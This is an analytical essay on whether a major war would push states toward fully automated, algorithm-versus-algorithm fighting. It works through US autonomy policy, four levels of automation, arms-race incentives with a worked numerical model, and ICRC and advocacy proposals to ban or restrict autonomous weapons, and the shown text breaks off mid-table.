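# Would a Major War Push States Toward Algorithm-Versus-Algorithm Warfare?

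## What algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare means

Algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare is fighting in which both sides' automated systems respond to each other faster than people can follow. In November 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told a National Security Commission on AI conference in Washington, covered by VentureBeat, that a future fight "has to be algorithm against algorithm". Shanahan ran the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office then in charge of bringing artificial intelligence into the US armed forces, and had earlier directed Project Maven, which brought technology companies into military AI work.

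Shanahan argued that parts of a future battle may play out in microseconds, too fast for people to make decisions. If Americans relied on human decisions against an enemy using machines, they would run "an unacceptably high risk of losing that conflict". He also wanted rigorous testing before any such system reached the field, so that it would not "take on a life of its own". Much of the conversation was about repairing relations with Google, which had pledged to leave Project Maven after its employees protested. His remark was a forecast by an official who was pressing for faster adoption, and it depended on his assumption about the speed of future battles.

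The same reasoning has since appeared in US doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not release, new guidance on how its forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and according to a passage quoted in its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The statements can both be true because the official was describing current systems, not what the military may need in the future.

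### Who decides on an attack

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". (To engage a target is to attack it.) Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and a drone that a pilot flies by remote control is not autonomous, however advanced it is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group means particular targets, such as one formation of tanks, rather than any tanks of a certain model.

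A scenario in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows where the difficulties begin. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Suppose one drone's camera now picks up a vehicle under some trees, and its software classifies the vehicle as a tank.

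Under human approval, the drone sends an operator a picture of the vehicle and waits. The operator checks that it is an enemy tank, looks for civilians nearby, and authorises or refuses the attack. Each vehicle needs a separate decision. Under human supervision, the drone starts its attack without waiting and continues unless the operator calls it off. The operator may not be able to do so in time, for example when watching thirty drones over a poor radio link.

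Delegation means letting a machine decide to attack without a person approving that particular attack. Supervision is therefore a form of delegation in which a person can still step in to stop an attack. If the enemy jams the radio link and the drones keep hunting for targets, the engagement becomes fully automated, meaning that no person approves each attack or can intervene in time.

Writers often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop". Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to common belief. The policy permits delegation under certain conditions. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats have described this phrase as deliberately vague because the right level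 varies with the situation. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack and fire on equipment.

The scattered tanks remain a hard case because the formation the commander selected no longer exists. One could argue equally that the drones are finishing an attack a person ordered or that they are now choosing targets themselves. Just Security leans towards the second reading, since the search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original order. The Department of Defense's older *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) addressed a related problem by barring unmanned semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets if they lost communications. The policy section of the 2023 version omits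 this rule, although a weapon designed to pick new targets after losing communications would still count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days.

### Four levels of automated fighting

Approval and supervision describe control over a single attack, while forecasts like Shanahan's concern the share of a battle or war that machines would conduct. Four levels help distinguish these claims.

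At level 1, a machine finishes an attack on a target that a person chose. The usual technique is terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. People piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American explosive drone, until the final dive, when software took over. The Pentagon classifies such weapons as semi-autonomous.

At level 2, a person sets the area, the period and the type of target, and a machine picks targets within those limits. The person who launches such a weapon may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and automatic defences on warships work on a similar principle. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, which reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator. People still decide a good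 deal at level 2. The US directive, for example, requires a weapon to keep its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and to break off or ask for instructions if it cannot.

At level 3, both sides' machines respond to each other across a battle too fast for people to follow. People can still design the systems, set their limits and perhaps switch them off, but they cannot judge the individual moves. A large stock of level 2 weapons would not by itself produce such a battle. A thousand drones hunting for tanks would each act separately unless something coordinated them and reacted to the enemy's systems. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, analysts at the Washington research institute CSIS, make a related distinction between autonomy in a single weapon and autonomy in the software that directs a whole force by merging sensor data and assigning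 tasks. They expect such software to make decisions all the way from detection to the choice of weapon "eventually". They write that truly autonomous networked warfare exists only when both kinds of autonomy are in place.

At level 4, machines decide whether to widen or end the war, for example by striking another country's territory or by accepting a ceasefire. At level 3, fast exchanges between machines can also widen a war without anyone choosing to, but no one has given the machines that decision. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it has little bearing on level 4. It also excludes cyber operations, although some defensive software already finds and repairs flaws without waiting for a person.

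Algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare usually means level 3, the only level at which Shanahan's microseconds make sense. But the evidence offered for it often comes from lower on the scale. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes AI-driven autonomous systems as decisive in recent conflicts and cites Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. Most of those drones are not autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single remotely piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack. The casualty figure is evidence that drones are important, but most of the drones behind it do not reach even level 1.

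Bondar and Mande make a similar slip. They write that no one has yet fielded a weapon with true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest. Some pages later, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement, and they use this as a reason for the United States to hurry. Even if the later statement is right, it concerns individual drones at level 2.

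A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer denies. Even if the analysts are right, this was not algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare either, because the drones were attacking people and trucks and no opposing machine was responding.

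A deeper reason the lower levels cannot stand in for level 3 is that militaries may delegate for different reasons at each level. In the tank scenario, twenty minutes pass before the swarm takes off, so an operator who needs ten more seconds to approve a target makes little difference to the attacker. The brigade might instead delegate because its radio link is jammed or because it has too few operators for so many drones. Those pressures are serious, but they differ from the one Shanahan described. A better radio link or more staff could relieve them, but such fixes would not help in an exchange that is over before a person has seen it.

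### Racing to build, and letting go in war

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why states would build such weapons even if they would rather keep people in charge. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes how this can fuel competition and sour relations even between states that seek only security, a process known as the spiral model.

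The strength of the dilemma varies with circumstances. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, analysed it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation becomes more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual cheating does great harm, and when each side expects the other to hold back. Jervis added that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, both of which depend partly on technology.

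Automated weapons do badly on some of these counts. If Shanahan is right, a state that holds back alone loses the war, which is about the worst harm a rival's cheating could do. States also struggle to see what a rival has actually done. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call on each attack. The same aircraft can operate at level 1 or level 2, depending on its settings and its users' orders. A rival can't learn those orders by counting the aircraft, and may well assume the worst.

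The Altius also shows why two things often called an arms race need separating. One is the peacetime race to develop weapons through research, budgets, tests and new organisations, which is already extensive. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy, quoted in the Royal Australian Air Force's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021), already called the drive to develop new military technologies "relentless". The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon plans to establish it by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, though support in Congress is uncertain.

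The other is pressure to delegate during a war, when the weapons already exist. If the enemy is jamming the links or sending more drones than the crews can handle, a commander has to decide whether to let the machines attack without approval. A government in a peacetime race acts on guesses about its rival and has years to test what it buys. The wartime commander may need only to give an order and have settings changed, and may see positions lost and crews killed by evening if he or she refuses.

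A state can lead the race for autonomy and still keep human approval throughout a war, as the reported practice with the Altius suggests, while a state that never planned for autonomy can improvise it under fire by loading new software onto drones it already has. A new command or a large budget therefore shows that a state wants the option of delegating, but is only weak evidence that it will use that option.

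Shanahan's own sentence conflates having the machines with letting them fight without human approval. The danger he named is that the other side "has the machines and the algorithms and we don't". That is an argument for having them. It supports letting them fight without human approval only if a side that keeps people approving attacks will lose to a side whose machines attack without approval. Most of the disagreement is about whether that is true, and about what states could do if it were.

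Three positions have formed. The first, associated with former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work and Chinese writing on a "battlefield singularity", is that competition will force automation, because any state that insists on human approval will lose to a rival that doesn't. The second is that binding law can stop this. The Red Cross and a growing number of states want rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The third is that humans will still direct war however much of the fighting machines take over, because commanders and governments will neither want nor be able to hand over the judgments that decide a war.

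## The case that competition will force states to automate

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, did more than anyone else to shift Pentagon spending towards autonomous systems. In March 2016 he told a Washington Post event that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports that he made an exception for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". In the same interview, which Scharre (2018) quotes in *Army of None*, Work worried about a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and said that if one appeared, the United States would "have to make decisions about how to compete".

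Two months later, Work put the worry as a question, quoted in Scharre's briefing slides, *Ground Robotics*. He described a case in which competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people, and the Terminators turn out to decide faster. "Even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" He accepted that the machines might have worse judgment than people, but feared they could still win by deciding faster.

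Work himself expected people teamed with machines to win. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he cited a 2005 chess contest in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and chess programs. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was less sure. According to Breaking Defense (2016), he warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control, and alarmed Army leaders replied that robots without a person in the loop would shoot civilians. In remarks quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true. Seriously*, Kendall said that Americans take care not to kill civilians, and that an adversary who worries less about that can "make decisions more quickly".

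Kendall's answer mixes two sources of the speed he feared, skipping the check for civilians and letting a machine decide when to fire. An army that skips the check will shoot sooner even without autonomous weapons, so only the speed gained from the machine is an argument for delegation.

Work had already accepted considerable delegation without pressure from a rival. He told Scharre that the United States would eventually fire missiles from 150 nautical miles at an area holding a Russian battalion and let them choose among the tanks, guns and infantry vehicles. "I see no problem in that," he said. He also accepted weapons that circle an area and decide when to strike, provided commanders had first estimated the danger to civilians and friendly troops. All of this is level 2. He did not accept a weapon with general intelligence that would make every decision itself. He said the United States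 would reconsider only if its adversaries built such weapons and their speed put American forces, still operating at a human pace, at a disadvantage in battle.

Work's forecast in office depended on someone else delegating to machines first, and on that delegation succeeding. After he left the Pentagon he dropped these conditions, telling the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". In 2016 he had also predicted that within ten to fifteen years, or by 2026 to 2031, it would become clear when and where the United States would delegate.

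### An arms race in speed

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has turned Work's question into a general mechanism he calls an "arms race in speed". He explained it in an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Each military would rather keep people in charge but sees that faster reactions win engagements, so each speeds up to avoid falling behind, and none gains a lasting lead. Scharre compared this to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms trade within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in.

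The comparison with trading is a good guide to how the race would run once it had begun, but a poorer guide to how it would begin. A trading firm learns every day whether its algorithm makes money, but an army gets no such daily results. Scharre himself said that the final test is what works on the battlefield, and that militaries tend to be conservative because they never really know what will work until they fight. A government that speeds up in peacetime is therefore guessing what will work in the next war.

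Scharre expects the change to be slow. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, and he imagines this limited form of automated fighting growing until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. People would direct the swarms as a coach directs a team from the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene at a given moment. He said this "might take several decades". In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he was more doubtful, putting battlefield-wide swarming "decades away, if at all". He thinks the pressure to automate applies only to certain kinds of fighting, and that armies will keep real choices about how they use the technology.

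He also rejects the idea that states are already in an arms race over military AI. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and the real contest was over which armed forces could learn to use it. The Pentagon's later $54 billion request for autonomous warfare makes the point about spending look dated, but doesn't affect the point about learning.

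Chinese officers have described a similar end point. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, wrote that combat will keep accelerating until it reaches a "singularity", after which the human brain cannot handle the changing battlefield and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Elsa Kania's study *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, brought this Chinese thinking to English-language readers. In the United States, the retired general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain called much the same thing "hyperwar".

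These writers were forecasting, not announcing policy, but forecasts can have some of the same effects. An American officer who reads Chen and a Chinese officer who reads Work can each come to believe that the other side is preparing to delegate decisions to machines, and little more than that belief is needed to start a security dilemma.

### Why human approval might fail even if states keep it

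Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, take the argument furthest. Work's case for human-machine teams assumes that because people and machines can each do things the other can't, the two together will outperform either alone. In their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Hill and Gerras reject that conclusion, arguing that adding a slow part to a fast system can damage the whole.

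Their title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt and end up hiding them in their hats. Hill and Gerras argue that in a future war, more sensors and drones will produce more decisions, with less time for each. When a person must approve each decision, the later ones are delayed and rest on increasingly old information. People under that strain approve recommendations in batches or without reading them, and some change the software's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The software then makes the decisions in practice, even though the army still formally has human approval.

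Proponents of this view cite Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". If human approval is this cursory, requiring it slows a state down and adds little judgment.

War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay in a series, questions how valuable human judgment in war was to begin with. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that expert intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular, practice is frequent and feedback comes quickly. War seldom meets any of these conditions, and many people who make mistakes in it die before they can learn from them.

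Hill and Gerras conclude that "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under great uncertainty, is "probably inevitable". They say they take no pleasure in this conclusion, but they want the United States to prepare for it. In the last essay of the series (Hill and Gerras 2024), the preparations they recommend include arms control, so they think such weapons could be limited even if they are inevitable.

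Lavender is weaker evidence for their case than it looks. Another user complained that the targets never ended and that there were "another 36,000 waiting", but Israel's own software had produced that queue. Lavender does support the claim that overloaded people stop checking. It doesn't support the claim that a rival leaves a state no choice, because no opposing machine was setting the pace and Israel could have slowed down without losing an exchange.

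### Reaction time, lost links and too few operators

People who say that war will force armies to delegate to machines may be thinking of any of several pressures. Scharre named two in his slides, speed and the loss of communications. Another is the number of weapons each operator must handle. These pressures work differently and lead to different levels of automation.

**Reaction time.** If a warship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, closing at one kilometre a second, the crew has 30 seconds to identify it, decide and fire, and the interceptor needs part of that time to fly out. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of three seconds for each. Training can't make people fast enough, so the navy gives the ship an automatic mode. The attacker's natural response is to send faster missiles or more of them, which cuts the time again. Work described this in 2015, when he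 said the time available to air defences was steadily shrinking. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that calculates where a rocket will land and holds its fire if that is empty ground.

He gave another example from electronic warfare. In the past, a US aircraft could not counter an unfamiliar enemy signal during the flight on which it met it. The crew flew home, specialists studied and copied the signal, and a countermeasure came later. Two Pentagon research programmes, ARC and BLADE, aimed to have software work out the countermeasure during the same flight. If the enemy's software changes the signal in response, both sides have reached level 3 using only radio waves.

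In these cases the enemy does set the pace, but the machines are shooting at missiles or jamming signals. Using machines to attack people is a further step. Kendall described one such step to Scharre. He had sat in an Israeli tank whose Trophy system automatically shot down a rocket-propelled grenade, and he wondered about letting it fire back at the place the shot had come from. Automatic return fire might prevent a second shot and save the crew, but it might also kill anyone standing there. Through a series of such additions, each of which looks sensible, an army could move from automatic defence to automatic attack without ever deciding to give machines control of the battle.

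A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and the enemy can jam that link. The army must decide beforehand whether a drone that loses its link should turn back, crash, finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for targets on its own. An army that requires approval for each attack will lose whatever the drone could have done after the link failed.

In the planned tests of Taranis, a British experimental combat drone, the aircraft would fly to a search area and send back what it found, and a mission commander on the ground would then verify the target and authorise a simulated shot. Without a communications link, the commander would receive nothing to verify and the sequence would stop. The programme's manager told an interviewer in 2016 that releasing a weapon would always require a human element under Britain's past rules of engagement, but added that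 the rules "could change".

Two armies that both insist on human approval would still push each other towards autonomy if both were good at jamming, as Russian and Ukrainian forces are. This pressure therefore doesn't depend on an enemy that has already delegated decisions to machines or is more willing to take risks. It is also limited. Terminal guidance at level 1, or a search within a set area at level 2, makes up for a broken link, and neither requires the two sides' machines to react to each other.

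**Militaries have too few operators.** In 2015, Work said that a single unmanned system still needed several operators, and that the Pentagon wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm. That goal makes sense because, at today's three to six people per drone strike, a thousand simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000 people.

Most of those people, however, do jobs other than approving attacks. Suppose software does all the flying and searching, each of the thousand drones finds a possible target once every ten minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check one. The drones then send 100 requests a minute and each operator can clear two, so 50 operators can keep up. A staff shortage is therefore a strong reason to automate piloting but a much weaker reason to give up human approval of attacks.

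But if the whole swarm reaches an enemy column at once, a thousand requests arrive together, and the same 50 operators need ten minutes to clear them. By then the vehicles have scattered. Hill and Gerras's batches then become tempting. A commander might approve the column as a single target, which US policy allows for a specific group that an operator has selected, or might let the drones attack without approval.

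Scharre thinks swarms would eventually change how armies are commanded. A human commander usually directs three to five subordinate units, because a person cannot keep track of many more, so armies are organized in layers. Software could coordinate thousands of drones without those layers. If that proved decisive, he argues, other armies might have to copy it to survive. This is how large numbers of drones could lead to level 3 on land, and it depends on the drones cooperating with each other.

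### A worked example

All three pressures make delegation attractive, but they do not explain why a state that thinks delegation is too dangerous would follow a rival into it. A small model with illustrative numbers helps show why it might.

In a simple model of a war between two states, each state either keeps human approval or delegates to algorithms. If only one delegates, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points and its rival's falls by 10. If both delegate, neither's chance changes. Each state values a point gained at 1 and a point lost at −2.5. Delegation also causes accidents, such as attacks on civilians or on a state's own troops. A cautious state values the expected harm from these accidents at −15, and a risk-tolerant state at −5. If neither state delegates, both score 0.

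If two states are both cautious, whichever delegated alone would gain 10 but lose 15, so neither has a reason to start and both can hold back. But they have to trust each other. If one comes to believe that the other has delegated, it expects to lose 25 by holding back and 15 by following, so it will follow even if the belief is false. Both can then end up at -15, although neither wanted to delegate first.

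If a risk-tolerant state replaces one of them, it gains 10 by delegating and loses 5 to the danger, for a net gain of 5, so it delegates first. The cautious state would then lose 25 by holding back but only 15 by following, so it follows, which cancels its rival's advantage. The cautious state finishes at -15 and the tolerant one at -5, whereas each would have finished at 0 if both had held back. As Work fears, competition leads the cautious state to delegate even though it considers delegation just as dangerous as before.

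Much depends on the weight of 2.5 given to each lost point. If a lost point counts for only 1, the same as a gained point, a cautious state facing a rival that has delegated loses 10 by holding back and 15 by following, so it holds back. Whatever the rival does, delegating improves the cautious state's position by 10 but brings a loss of 15. The rival's delegation therefore leaves the cautious state worse off but gives it no reason to copy.

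A state delegates first if the value it places on the points it would gain exceeds the harm from accidents. It follows a rival that has delegated if the value it places on the points it would otherwise lose exceeds that harm. A rival can therefore lead it to delegate only if the harm from accidents falls between these two values, which here are 10 and 25. If the state weighs gains and losses equally, the two values are the same and the rival's choice doesn't affect its decision.

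So "our rivals will do it, and we'll have to follow" needs another premise. The obvious one is that defeat hurts more than victory helps, which is plausible for a state that fears losing its territory or its government. The premise could also be that states are blamed for automating first but not for following. If 6 of the cautious state's 15 were the disgrace of being first to let machines kill, only 9 would remain once a rival had gone first, and the state would follow even if it weighed gains and losses equally.

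A major war raises the stakes. Suppose every point gained or lost counts double while accidents do the same harm. The cautious state now gains 20 by delegating first and loses 15 to accidents, so it no longer waits for a rival to delegate. Scharre's discussion of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea, follows the same logic. Samsung, its maker, insists that a person must decide to fire. But Scharre writes that the risks of a fully autonomous gun could be well worth taking for South Korea, because its survival may depend on that border.

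If accidents also become twice as harmful, the cautious state would lose 30 to gain 20 by automating first, so it goes back to waiting, though it will still automate if its rival does.

| Case | Gain from delegating first | Loss from holding back alone | Accident cost | What the cautious state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 25 | 15 | Waits, but follows a rival |
| Gains and losses count equally | 10 | 10 | 15 | Holds back in either case |
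| Stakes doubled | 20 | 50 | 15 | Delegates first |
| Stakes and accident costs doubled | 20 | 50 | 30 | Waits, but follows a rival |

A bigger war therefore pushes a cautious state to automate first only if the stakes grow faster than the harm from accidents. They probably do when the accident is a drone hitting a friendly truck. Between nuclear powers, a mistaken attack could widen the war, so the harm from an accident might grow as fast as the stakes or faster.

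In the model, the tolerant state also does better than under mutual restraint only while it alone delegates. If scores build up steadily over the war, it gains 5 for each month alone and loses 5 for each month after its rival catches up, so delegating first leaves it better off only if its lead lasts more than half the war. A government that expected its rival to catch up quickly would do better to hold back, if it trusted the rival to do the same, though one that expected to win within weeks might disregard that risk.

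*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a fuller model of a technology race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can cut safety to go faster. More teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely. Enmity here means how much a team minds a rival's victory, and it plays a role similar to that of the 2.5 above. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how knowledge affects risk in races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

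Both papers concern the race to build a technology, which differs in important ways from a wartime decision to delegate. A team that wins the race to powerful AI may keep its lead permanently, whereas an army that delegates first may find that its enemy has done the same within days. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's carelessness brings disaster on everyone. In the worked example, each state suffers only from its own accidents, which understates the harm they would do in a war. Counting the harm to the other side would make mutual delegation worse for both states, but it wouldn't change either state's choice, because a state can't reduce its rival's accidents by holding back.

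### What has to be true

The argument is strongest where machine speed decides the outcome. If delegation shifted the odds by 4 points instead of 10, the tolerant state would gain 4 points, lose 5 and so choose not to delegate, and the cautious state would not delegate even if its rival did. The forecasts of hyperwar therefore depend on speed being decisive, which has to be shown separately for each kind of fighting. Seconds decide whether a ship survives a missile, but they may make no difference to an attack that took twenty minutes to launch.

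The argument also requires some state to automate first. In 2015, Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", and he pointed to Soviet plans for an automated system of sensors and missiles. But an army that distrusts its soldiers could just as well distrust its software. A mistaken belief that a rival had automated would also start the race, and the mistake would be hard to correct because outsiders can't see a weapon's settings.

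A cautious state will follow a rival in automating only if it weighs defeat more heavily than the accidents it expects. A major war will make it automate first only if the stakes outweigh the harm from those accidents. Only evidence, not a model, can show how governments have weighed such concerns in past wars and how likely automated systems are to escalate a conflict.

Finally, the argument holds only if the states cannot enforce mutual restraint. In the worked example, even the risk-tolerant state ends up worse off than if neither had delegated, so it too would gain from a limit that both sides kept. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on war but has said he doesn't know how anyone would enforce one.

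## The case for stopping the race by law

Advocates of a treaty accept that a state deciding alone may have to copy its rivals. They therefore want states to agree, before a war starts, on a limit that holds for both sides.

Two German researchers, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, made this argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They agreed with Robert Work that the demand for speed would tempt states to take people out of the decision to attack, but they saw this as a reason for a ban, while Work saw it as a reason to think about how to compete.

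### Why a ban would have to come early

Altmann and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with nuclear ones. Building a nuclear bomb requires ores, centrifuges and a huge government programme, and other states can try to block the supplies. Autonomous weapons require mostly software, plus sensors and vehicles that civilian companies already sell. The price of lidar, the optical sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Once the software exists, others can copy it at almost no cost or steal it by hacking, so a leading state would not keep its lead for long.

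Altmann and Sauer also expected less scrupulous actors to find autonomous weapons easier to acquire. An army or militia willing to hit civilians can do without the software that a law-abiding army needs to reliably tell them from soldiers. According to Altmann and Sauer, it was already possible in 2017 to make a remotely piloted combat drone fire by itself whenever its software recognised a simple pattern.

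This is a good argument about how the weapons would spread, but a weaker one about why a major power would let them attack without human approval. Altmann and Sauer accepted that crude weapons might not stand up to those of a well-equipped enemy. A militia whose drones shoot at anything that moves endangers civilians, but it gives the United States no military reason to stop requiring human approval for its own attacks. The pressure to drop that requirement comes from the few states that could build good autonomous weapons, so a treaty would have to hold among them above all.

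Altmann and Sauer argue for banning autonomous weapons quickly because arms races gather speed. Governments that believe a rival is about to field an important new weapon hurry their own, and the weapons arrive before diplomats have agreed on anything. A ban would then require armies to give up weapons they have bought and planned around. Altmann and Sauer (2016) wrote bluntly of autonomous weapons in *Speed Kills* that "no one has them – yet". In 2017 some states were ahead in the technology, but the two still saw no clear division between haves and have-nots.

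That was debatable even then, since Israel's radar-hunting Harpy was already more than twenty years old, though Altmann and Sauer reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack various kinds of target. By June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was calling autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). States can now act early only on particular kinds of autonomous weapon, such as those that target people.

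Altmann and Sauer wanted to ban a practice rather than the technology itself. Their model was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes but lets armies use lasers for other purposes. They also considered a narrower agreement, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous systems, especially swarms, and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. This agreement would directly address algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare, but they dismissed it because the states concerned would lose too much military capability to agree.

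But a complete ban would disadvantage those states even more, so the objection also applies to their own proposal. They hoped governments would find a ban worth the effort because it would also meet the legal and ethical objections.

### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at machines

Many advocates now ask for less than a complete ban. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Sauer called the plan "potentially game-changing" in Defense One (2021) because the ICRC's position had strongly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

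One prohibition would cover weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), likely examples are weapons that use machine learning, especially if they keep changing after launch, and certain swarms.

The other would cover weapons that target people directly. Someone who sends out a drone to hunt soldiers must judge beforehand whether every attack it might make will be lawful. But a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, whereas a tank is far more likely to remain a lawful target. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to fire it.

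The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. That would exclude a bus carrying troops, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

Even against tanks and ships, the ICRC would limit a weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks, and would allow its use only where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

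Under these rules, the brigade in the earlier tank scenario could still send its swarm if the software was predictable, no civilians were nearby and the search ended after a set time. The rule depends on what triggers the attack, so the drones could destroy a tank even if that killed the crew inside, but they could not chase the crew if they jumped out and ran.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, wants much the same. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or don't allow "meaningful human control". Users of all other autonomous weapons would have to understand them well enough and limit where and how long they operate.

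The Stop Killer Robots coalition's reasons go further than the ICRC's legal argument, which would weaken if software could reliably recognise surrender. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), the coalition rejects machines that target people, even under meaningful human control, because they reduce people to objects, an objection that better software would not remove. Human Rights Watch has taken a stricter line on regulation, arguing that limits on where fully autonomous weapons may be used would not keep them away from actors with little regard for human life.

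The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, also worries about drones used in large numbers. Its post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) estimates that a small drone able to find and kill a person might cost $100 if mass-produced. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. One person could order such an attack without an army to carry it out, which is why the institute counts these drones as weapons of mass destruction. A commenter objected that drones at that price fly only about 100 metres and that most people would be indoors or in vehicles. The estimate is a guess about future technology, but it explains why the institute would start with weapons aimed at people.

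The institute is less troubled by weapons that attack crewed military vehicles, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate. It accepts automatic missile defence because the target is not human (Jones, 2020, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*). The line between these groups is not firm, however. Jones concedes that users might quickly adapt small drones from one type of target to another.

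### What machines could still do to each other

These rules are mainly meant to protect people, so they allow a good deal of fighting between machines. The ICRC's version would apply to some familiar cases roughly as follows.

| Case | Result under the ICRC's rules |
|---|---|
| Terminal guidance onto a tank that a person chose | Not covered |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Allowed away from civilians, with limits on area, time and number of attacks |
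| Drone that searches for soldiers | Banned |
| Warship's automatic defence against missiles | Allowed, with supervision where feasible |
| Swarm that keeps learning while it fights another swarm | Probably banned as unpredictable |
| Software that changes its jamming in response to the enemy's | Probably not covered |

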